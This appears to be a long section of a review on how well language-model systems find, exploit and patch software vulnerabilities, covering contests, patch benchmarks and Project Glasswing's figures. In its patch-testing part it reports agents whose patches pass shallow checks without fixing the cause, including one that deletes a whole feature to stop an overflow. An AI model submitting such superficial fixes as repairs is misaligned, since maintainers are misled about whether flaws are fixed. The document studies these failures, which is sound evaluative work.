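The finalists' systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. This is the contest's best evidence that language models were following what programs do. Some of these flaws could be reached only with a valid file in a complicated format, and others lay behind compression, text encodings or pattern checks. Random changes to an input seldom get past such obstacles, but a model can read the code that checks the input and write a script that builds a valid one. Besides its models, Fuzzing Brain's system had only ordinary parallel fuzzing, and it still proved several of these flaws.

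However, no team ran its system with the models removed, and the logs are too incomplete to trace most successes to one technique. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task was to examine a recent change, which narrowed down where the system had to look. The models also had trouble with exact calculation. Every system failed on two C flaws that required working through encryption or bit-level operations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models need tools to check such steps.

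Judging the 13 reports was the task most like the yes-or-no questions in most tests of detection. 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on a model's judgment, got ten right, and Shellphish, which relied on it entirely, got nine. A system that called every report valid would have got eight. With so few reports, these scores are little evidence that either team's system judged better than that. Trail of Bits accepted a report only when it matched a flaw that its system had already proved. It could judge only one report this way, which it got right.

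### Three designs compared

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many methods in parallel, including several fuzzers, a form of symbolic execution, and agents that looked for likely flaws and wrote inputs to trigger them. The methods shared the inputs they found. Eight different patching agents worked on repairs, and the system stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Failures were common in the contest, so it was useful to have other methods that might still succeed when one failed. This approach was also the most expensive.

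Trail of Bits used models more sparingly. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. Models wrote scripts that generated inputs, and separate agents diagnosed flaws, planned repairs, wrote them and learned from failed attempts. Trail of Bits says that it used only models without built-in reasoning. It used Claude Sonnet 4 most, followed by two versions of GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 has an optional reasoning mode, which the company presumably left off.

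Trail of Bits' second place is good evidence that a system can do well without a reasoning model if people have already broken the problem into manageable steps. It is only weak evidence that a reasoning model wouldn't have helped, because nobody ran the same system with and without one. Theori, which used the reasoning model o3 more than any other model, would have come second without its penalty. It spent about $151 per point, compared with Trail of Bits' $181.

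Theori's system, RoboDuck, left more decisions to its models. Agents and a static analyzer listed possible bugs, a model ranked them by confidence, and other agents used a debugger to try to reach and trigger each one. RoboDuck earned the most points for proofs in Java (31.6), followed by Fuzzing Brain (29.7), which also depended heavily on models. 42-b3yond-6ug, which used models only to support its fuzzers, came second to Team Atlanta on proofs in C (49.1 points to 52.6) but scored only 21.1 in Java.

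This pattern fits the fuzzer's own results, which included most of the C flaws but few of the Java ones. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores the fairer comparison because nearly all the Java tasks came early, when most systems were still running. But Team Atlanta's system failed on a Java project with seven planted flaws, which may be why it didn't lead in Java.

### What the contest left out

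Planted flaws make recall easy to measure because the organizers know how many there are, but they can also contain clues that real flaws lack. Three were backdoors that the organizers had labelled with a "flag" string, and a patch only had to delete the backdoors. Five others repeated the same mistake within one large function. A system could recognize either kind partly from the text, so finding them is weaker evidence of understanding than handling a compressed file format.

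The organizers removed another difficult part of the job by supplying 301 harnesses for the scored tasks. They excluded five projects without harnesses from the scoring. A harness determines which code an outside input can reach, and tests on isolated functions often leave out this information. A system working on an unfamiliar project might have to write its own harness, and could easily write one that triggers apparent flaws no attacker could reach.

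The scoring was also more lenient than most maintainers would be. Being wrong half the time reduced a score by only 6%, but a volunteer who had to investigate every wrong report might soon stop reading them. Extra proofs of the same flaw carried no accuracy penalty. The organizers tested patches, but a patch can pass tests without removing the cause of a flaw.

### AI systems against human teams

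Most contests between AI systems and people use the capture-the-flag format, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden strings called flags. The puzzles include breaking ciphers and attacking websites as well as finding flaws in programs, so overall rank only roughly measures skill at reading code.

In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in several contests designed for people. Claude solved no challenges in the qualifying round of DEF CON's contest, which is one of the hardest. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb for about 180 teams, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that AI agents beat most of their human competitors in two larger tournaments organized by Palisade Research that year.

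A contest in November 2025 gave human-only teams and teams with AI the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was a human-only team, while the best team with AI solved 32. Some of the overall gap could reflect differences between the teams that chose to use AI and those that didn't.

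By 2026, purely human comparison groups were harder to find. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that the first AI entrant in the finals of South Korea's Codegate contest came 18th in the general division in July, but also that skill at combining several AI models helped decide the winner. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how the top team at the Swiss contest Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The remaining three, none of which mainly tested understanding of code, involved a file of about eight gigabytes, a game on a physical console, and talking the organizers into giving something away.

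Macaulay and colleagues also found that web challenges stayed hard for AI longest when the difficulty lay in the behavior of a running system and nobody had published a solution to a similar problem. They became easier once someone published one. This suggests that AI sometimes succeeds by recognizing a known type of flaw, although the study relies on observation and three interviews rather than a controlled test.

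*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting, a university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched it for weaknesses, and the researchers scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were real. About 97% of all the professionals' reports were valid, compared with about two thirds of those from the five agent setups in the ranking.

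The software around the model mattered here too. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler agent program. The model was the same each time, so its existing understanding of programs can't explain the differences. As in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, much of the work was exploring machines and settings rather than reading source code.

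Human bug hunters have also started using these tools. Pwn2Own, a contest to demonstrate previously unknown flaws in current products, reached its maximum capacity for the first time in Berlin in 2026. Trend Micro (2026), which runs the event, sees this as a sign that AI agents are changing the field, but a full schedule doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found.

### Attacking and patching in the same match

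In most of these contests, the target does not change while a team attacks it. 新浪科技's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a contest called CyberArena in which two AI agents attack each other's services while repairing their own. Twelve combinations of model and agent software played 466 matches, each with three 20-minute rounds. Agents earned points for taking the opponent's flags, protecting their own and keeping their service usable. An agent could not protect itself just by switching the service off. Of the 40 challenges, 26 came from real, publicly known vulnerabilities.

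Repairs made attacks much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the challenges when nobody was defending the target. By the third round of a match, they succeeded on those challenges 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. Scores on undefended targets can therefore greatly overstate how often an attack would work against a defender who is making repairs, at least when both sides start at the same time.

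Models that were good at attacking were usually good at defending too, with a correlation of 0.85. General ability could explain this. A model that was especially good at attacking one type of flaw was not reliably especially good at defending against it, except in cryptography.

Speed also mattered. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol took Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2. Opus independently found the same flaw and two variants of it, but installed all three repairs together after 18.9 minutes.

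## Tests of the patches that models write

The measured success rate of model-written patches depends heavily on how strictly researchers check them. In a 2026 test, a leading coding agent's patches stopped the known crash in 97% of tasks, but they also stopped related crashes and kept the program working as intended in only 59%. A common mistake is to add a check where the program crashes without fixing the error that caused the crash. Patching is harder than finding or exploiting a flaw on some benchmarks but not on others, mostly because the benchmarks give agents different amounts of information.

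### What a patch has to get right

Running one input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but no single run can prove a patch correct. A correct patch has to prevent every input that used to trigger the flaw from doing so, preserve the intended behavior on all other inputs and add no new flaw. Patching a flaw may therefore take more understanding than finding it. But whoever writes the patch usually knows how the program fails, and many repairs are only a few lines long.

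Suppose that the original `greet`, without a length check, belongs to a slightly larger program:

```c
void farewell(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Goodbye, %s\n", name);
}

void visit(const char *input, int leaving) {
    if (strlen(input) >= 64) return;   /* should be 16 */
    if (leaving) farewell(input);
    else greet(input);
}
```

A tester enters a 40-character name with `leaving` set to zero, and `greet` crashes. A model given the crash report might add the earlier length check to `greet`. The program then builds, the crash stops, and every test with a short name still passes. But the same 40-character name with `leaving` set to one still overflows `farewell`. Changing 64 to 16 in `visit` would have fixed both functions.

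The weakest check of a patch is whether the program still builds. Stricter checks are whether the known failure stops, whether the project's own tests pass, whether fuzzing finds no related failure, and whether an expert agrees with the repair. The patch to `greet` passes the first three checks, and a fuzzer would expose its flaw only if the fuzzer could also set `leaving`. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs. It also says that a patch can pass every automatic check while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

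### How success falls as checks get stricter

Three benchmarks measured the same patches at several levels. These are percentages of all attempts, and each column adds a requirement to the one before it:

| Benchmark and system | Known failure stops | Fuzzing finds nothing | Behavior matches the reference | Reviewers find no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench, Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 39 | 11 | 4 |
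| PVBench, six combinations of system and model | 47 | not run | 27 | 24 |
| PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 82 | 59 | about 55 |

Meta's *Introducing AutoPatchBench* (2025) presents 136 flaws that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects. Meta tested a simple patching tool on 113 of them, each with a cause confined to one function. The tool gave the model the functions named in the crash report and let it try again if the crash persisted. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches that stopped the crash, and 44 of these passed ten more minutes of fuzzing. Only 12 of the 44 also left the patched program's variables in the same state as the developers' repair did. Security experts who read the 44 patches accepted five.

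All five good patches were among the 12 that passed the comparison of variables, so the comparison accepted seven bad patches and rejected no good ones. *PatchBench* objects that such a comparison can reject a good patch, because two correct programs may hold different values as they run. That didn't happen here, but five good patches are too few to rule it out.

Meta published these results in April 2025. The other models it tried also stopped about 60% of the crashes, and between 5% and 11% of their attempts passed all the automatic checks. These models are now well behind the best ones, and the patching program could change only one function, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do today. They do show that stopping a crash is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

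When developers repair a flaw, they often add a test that specifies what the program should now do with the input that used to crash it. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses these tests to check patches written by models. Its benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 flaws with such tests, from 20 projects. Three patching systems tried to repair each flaw five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4. In 47.1% of the 6,270 attempts, the patch stopped the failure and passed the project's existing tests. Of those patches, 42.3% failed the developers' new test. The success rate of the best combination, PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 83.5% to 50.1% when the new tests were included.

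One of the flaws was in PHP's `range()` function, which could crash when its two arguments had different types. The developers corrected the faulty condition so that mixed arguments went to the code for numbers. A model-written patch instead raised an error unless both arguments were text. It stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but it also caused an error for the valid call `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return ten numbers.

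A developer's test can also be too strict. Some tests in PVBench compare the exact text of an error message, so a patch that correctly rejects a bad input with a differently worded message could fail. A patch to `greet` that shortened long names would also fail if the maintainers' test expected an error. The 42.3% therefore probably includes some acceptable repairs that differ from the developers' choice. Some wrong repairs also pass the tests. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that passed and judged 74% equivalent to the developers' own, but 10% had only worked around a check.

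How reliably a patch that passed the basic tests also passed the new one depended on the type of flaw. Patches for null-pointer errors and overflows of fixed-size local memory, as in `greet`, often passed the basic tests but failed the new one. Yu and colleagues suggest that these flaws have well-known standard repairs, a null check or a length check, which models apply without dealing with the underlying problem. If so, models are relying on the surface of the code when they repair it, much as they did when judging isolated functions. For 28% of the flaws, the systems produced patches that passed the basic tests but never one that passed the developers' test, so trying again and keeping whatever passed the basic tests would not have helped.

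### Patches at the site of the crash

SEC-bench has 300 repair tasks drawn from OSS-Fuzz and CVE entries for C and C++ projects. A patch passes if the supplied input no longer triggers the flaw. *PatchBench* reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks on a budget of $5 per task.

In 92 of the same study's tasks, the developers had repaired a function that does not appear in the crash report. In 64% of these, Codex's patch changed a function that does appear there and still passed.

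A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, is a real counterpart to the `visit` example. mruby's compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array once there are 15 of them, but in one case it used the wrong threshold and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read beyond the value's memory. The developers corrected the threshold, while an agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls elsewhere could still read outside memory. If the first argument was an array, the program passed the check and ran with the wrong arguments without reporting an error.

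Some of the success on SEC-bench may also come from models remembering the developers' patches. The researchers scored each patch for similarity to the developers' patch, allowing for differences in comments and wording. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers', compared with 11% for the same models given only the relevant code and no tools. The researchers suspect that seeing more of the project helps the model recall the old patch. But it also helps the model work out the right repair, and a simple flaw may have only one natural fix, such as adding a length check to `greet`. The 25% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of copying.

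The team built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 projects, to make both shortcuts fail. They chose flaws whose repair lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They prepared a reference repair for every task by hand. An agent's patch must stop fuzzer-generated variants of the original crash, match the reference repair's output on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

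Eleven agents stopped the known crash in 83.1% of tasks on average, but their patches met all the conditions in only 45.3%. GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the crashes and solved 42.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, running in the same agent software, stopped only 77.9% but solved 44.1%. A benchmark that only reran the crash would have scored GPT-5 far above Gemini, which solved slightly more tasks. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. The agents included the three best systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, which did worse than general coding agents using the same model.

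Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed a later check, 41 added incomplete checks to the code near the crash site. Other patches by various agents rejected valid inputs or removed the feature that contained the flaw. In one task, an agent prevented an overflow in a network-analysis program by deleting all the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

The output comparison seems fair, at least for Codex. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none had really fixed the flaw. But about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place.

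Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%. Codex had used up the original budget on only 6.6% of tasks, so it usually stopped because it treated the task as finished. The agents could rerun the original crash, but they did not have the fuzzed variants or the reference outputs. Some of these failures may therefore have occurred because the agents aimed only to fix the crash they could see, rather than because they couldn't follow the program. A larger budget can't distinguish between these explanations, but showing the agents the extra failing inputs and letting them try again might.

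The drop from 97% to 59% in PatchBench is good evidence that rerunning one crash is a weak check. But PatchBench selects flaws with a distant cause, so its results don't estimate how often agents repair ordinary flaws.

### Other languages and new flaws

Most of these flaws are memory errors in C and C++. *PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pairs real CVEs in Python, JavaScript and Go with tests that try to trigger the flaw and tests of normal function. It has runnable material for 230 flaws. When *ExploreRepair* (2026) used it to evaluate a patching system, only 176 of the 230 had both kinds of test, and the test files for seven of those 176 would not compile. A success rate over all 230 would therefore mix patches that passed both kinds of test with patches never tested for broken features.

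*ExploreRepair* calls a patch "plausible" if the flaw no longer triggers, and "successful" only if the project's tests also pass. Even the second standard is no stricter than the one Yu and colleagues found unreliable, because PatchEval's unit tests need not cover the behavior that the patch changes.

Some models fail in the opposite way to PatchBench's agents and keep the program working without making it safe. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 model-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches scored 0.83 for preserving function but only 0.25 for fixing security. Just over half used a fundamentally wrong repair strategy, while 13% failed to compile. Models fixed up to 45% of infinite loops but none of the input-validation flaws. An infinite loop is usually visible in the code, whereas validation depends on which inputs the program should accept.

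Patches can also introduce flaws. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) checked patches for SWE-bench issues, most of which are ordinary bugs. Llama 3.3's patches added 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while the developers' patches for the same issues added 12. In one case, the model was asked to strengthen password storage and wrote a new, weaker method when it should have upgraded the existing one. The small model GPT-5.4 nano added three vulnerabilities on the benchmark's smaller test portion, where the developers added two. Newer models may have largely solved this problem, but the counts are too small to tell.

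Patches written by people are also an imperfect standard. *Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully remove the flaw, and 5% added a new one. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working alone produced a secure patch in 7 of 16 attempts and people working with language models did so in 8 of 16, which is no measurable difference. Most of the unsuccessful attempts ran out of time.

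### The FLAWED study

The most widely reported test of model-written patches comes from researchers at the password manager company 1Password. They call the patches FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The usual summary is the title of a podcast interview with one of the researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026).

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Hoodlet told Bressers that the flaws had to be less than two months old, so that the official repairs would not be in the models' training data. Each repair also required changes in several files, functions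 or code paths.

Each model wrote 540 patches per flaw, using nine different prompts in three environments, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 runs in which a model appeared to look up the official patch. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives a breakdown of the failures, which completes the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Result | Share of patches |
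|---|---|
| Flaw removed, behavior preserved | 26.0% |
| Flaw removed, but other behavior wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| At least one way to exploit the flaw left open | 49.3% |
| Flaw removed, but a new one added | 2.3% |
| Flaw not removed and a new one added | 2.2% |

The "half" that don't work are the last three groups, which make up 53.9% by 1Password's count. They include patches that blocked only some of the routes to the flaw. About three quarters of all the patches failed the stricter standard that a patch must also preserve behavior. More than a third of the patches that did remove the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the path to a dangerous operation without making the operation safe. For the Spring AI flaw, both models often wrote patches that escaped certain characters in the input, which marks them as ordinary text, but still passed the input to an unsafe evaluator. The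 sound repair was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

The researchers deliberately included mistakes in some prompts about the cause of the flaw or the right way to fix it. Clean repairs made up 31% of the patches when all the guidance was correct, and 15% when it was wrong. The overall figure of 26% is an average over the researchers' mixture of good and bad prompts, so 31% is the fairer estimate for a maintainer who has diagnosed the flaw correctly.

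The study's six thousand patches are good evidence about the six flaws they were meant to fix, but success varied widely between those flaws, so the patches are weaker evidence about other flaws. The researchers chose flaws that were hard to repair, and the models worked with default settings and cost limits. In an October 2026 update, 1Password acknowledged criticism that these limits may have held the agents back. In its response to the study, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers. The study is strong evidence against applying AI patches without review when a repair spans several parts of a program, but it doesn't show that half of AI patches fail in general.

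### Finding, exploiting and patching the same software

Two benchmarks test all three tasks on the same collection of software. *BountyBench* uses 40 flaws from 25 systems for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the Exploit and Patch tasks, the agent receives details of the flaw. In the Detect task it receives none. These are the success rates from 2025, in percent, with up to three attempts per task:

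| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0 | 32.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |

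The three commercial coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, but the custom agents were not. The same model, o3, patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex and 35% when run in the custom agent, which could only issue raw commands. The researchers note that the commercial tools are made for reading and editing code. Codex with o3 also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, which may have lowered its exploit score. The higher patching scores in this table are therefore better evidence about the agents' software than about how much understanding each task needs.

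A patch passed if it blocked one known exploit and the system's tests and health checks still succeeded. This check is fairly lenient, and some of the repairs were easy. In one system, an agent stopped users from deleting other organizations' projects by adding one condition to a database query. The patch scores might well have been lower under PatchBench's rules.

Every agent scores lowest on the Detect task, partly because it also requires a working exploit and so includes most of the Exploit task. *Antiproof* later counted any report that described the known flaw as a detection, and its system found 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws. The best earlier detection rate it cites is 20%. Systems and models had improved by then, but the easier criterion surely explains part of the increase, and the result does not account for false positives.

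EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 120 smart contract flaws from 40 security audits. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had the best exploitation score, 72%, and patched 41.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%. The commercial agents on BountyBench, by contrast, did better at patching than at exploiting.

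OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) attributes the agents' lead on exploit tasks to the clear goal of an attack, which lets an agent continue until the money is gone. In detection, agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw when the contract had several. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the patch and exploit tests use smaller selections of flaws than the detection test (TechInformed, *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*). OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, also found that at least four of the 120 entries were labelled as severe but couldn't be exploited in practice, though four is too few to explain gaps of this size.

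More importantly, EVMbench's agents, unlike BountyBench's, had to find each flaw before they could patch it. This step largely accounts for the low patch score. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites the benchmark's own experiments with hints, in which GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Hints also raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. In both benchmarks, then, agents could patch about 90% of the flaws when they knew what was wrong, at least under tests of this strictness.

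A model that can find a flaw can't always exploit it. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that happened after the release of every model they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But none of the five agents tested profitably attacked any of the 22 contracts, even with six hours for each. The agents had to combine loans, approvals and trades across several contracts, and often gave up after repeated failures. This result is probably out of date, because the models were from early 2026 and Mythos Preview later exploited everything in Anthropic's small updated test of smart contracts. It still shows that whether finding or exploiting a flaw is harder can depend on the target.

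No ranking of the three tasks holds across these benchmarks. Much of the apparent order comes from which steps each benchmark combines and how it checks the result. Newer combined scores don't establish a ranking either. In November 2026, the leading model on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) scored 80.36% for finding and patching together, which could hide a weakness in either task.

Hints have a more consistent effect, though it depends on what they contain. In BountyBench, success rose as agents received more of the original report. Naming only the type of weakness raised the total value of the flaws that the eight agents found from $9,700 to $18,705. For patching, a location alone can mislead. A crash report correctly shows where a program failed, but in SEC-bench it led many agents to the wrong function. A correct explanation of the cause is more useful, although in 1Password's harder cases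 even that led to a clean repair less than a third of the time.

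## Results from scanning software in use

Since April 2026, language models have found thousands of real flaws in widely used software. The largest public record comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By November, outside experts had checked about one in six of its findings in open-source code and judged 94% of those to be real. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Results in individual projects range from hundreds of repaired flaws to reports that were mostly wrong. Models can clearly detect vulnerabilities at a useful rate, but it is much harder to tell from these records how much they rely on understanding what programs do.

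### The first results of Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, by giving about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview. The partners search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work in detail, because the partners often fix their code without announcing what they found.

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two highest ratings. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report, reports that the project found over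 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. There is no public list of the flaws counted in these totals.

By May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202. They tried to reproduce each flaw and then judged how serious it was. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious.

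The model was therefore much better at finding real flaws than at judging their severity. Maintainers seem to be stricter than the security firms. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Severity depends partly on how people use the software and who can reach the flawed code, and a model can't always learn these things from the code.

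Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to project that its existing candidates would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection assumes that the firms reviewed a typical sample of the 6,202 candidates, which is uncertain because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe.

By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wanted the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already given reasons for the low patch count: most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before publication, some repair flaws without announcing it, and many had more work than they could handle.

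Anthropic keeps the details secret because publishing them before a repair would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash. This makes it hard to rewrite a finding afterwards, but a matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

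### From candidates to repairs

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a dashboard of totals for the open-source scans. The figures below cover flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), and the August figures come from Garrity and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

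| | May 22 | Late August | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Judged real, as a share of reviewed | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The 94.2% is a kind of precision, but it applies to only 17% of the candidates. It also counts some reports that a maintainer wouldn't consider useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code.

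Better findings can't explain all of the rise from 91.4% to 94.2%. Between late August and November, the number of reviewed findings grew by 1,368, while the number judged real grew by 1,433. New reviews alone can't account for the extra 65, so the reviewers or Anthropic must have changed some older verdicts or removed some older findings from the count. These corrections may be justified, but they make the trend in this percentage a poor measure of whether the models are improving.

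In November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the status of the other 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of them (4.1%) as fixed, 4,866 (92.2%) only as reported to maintainers, and 193 (3.7%) as not yet reported.

Poireault goes too far in describing all 5,276 as validated, unique vulnerabilities. By the dashboard's count, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings in 680 projects and sent 3,225 of them (63%) straight to the maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

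The ledger shows 217 repairs, while the dashboard shows 629. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch, whether or not the maintainers answered the report. The ledger also seems to lag behind. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted only 27 fixed entries in June, although Anthropic had already announced 88 public advisories. The dashboard's figure is probably closer to the truth. If so, about 400 of the 4,866 flaws that the ledger shows as waiting for a repair already had one, leaving roughly 4,460 without a known patch.

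### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) accepts that AI is good at finding flaws but argues that the results fall far short of what Anthropic announced. Garrity points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between September and November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

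KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, checked the criticism against the dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but interpreted some of them in the least favorable way. The 15 new fixes are the clearest example, because the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over almost the same period, so repairs were slow but had not stopped.

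In the ledger, "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug, and flaws that were already known appear under other labels. The jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 therefore doesn't show that other people had found flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, although Garrity also treats it as a sign that they had. It is still reasonable to worry that others will find the flaws first. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic now sees more cases in which different people find the same flaw.

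VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVE entries by November, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knew of attacks exploiting two of the flaws. The small share is weak evidence that the project has found little, because maintainers decide whether to request a CVE entry, most of the reported flaws have no patch yet, and the partners' own discoveries may not be credited to Anthropic.

Garrity's strongest point concerns the gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which is large however it is counted. Anthropic attributes the gap to a shortage of people to check the findings. In October, it wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The table supports this explanation, since the models added 11,813 candidates between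 late August and November, more than eight times the increase in reviewed findings.

Review can't be the only bottleneck, though, because maintainers had already received the roughly 4,460 reports without a known patch. Hiring more reviewers would mostly add to that backlog. At the autumn's rate of about 208 patches in ten weeks, clearing it would take around four years. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, and Anthropic may not notice every repair.

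### The load on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. For each report, they have to work out whether the flaw is real and whether it matters, then write, test and release a fix. By May, several had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably counts only those that maintainers had already patched.

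Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster in their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security to business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the faster pace to the customers' control over their own software. They don't need to persuade an outside volunteer to look at a report.

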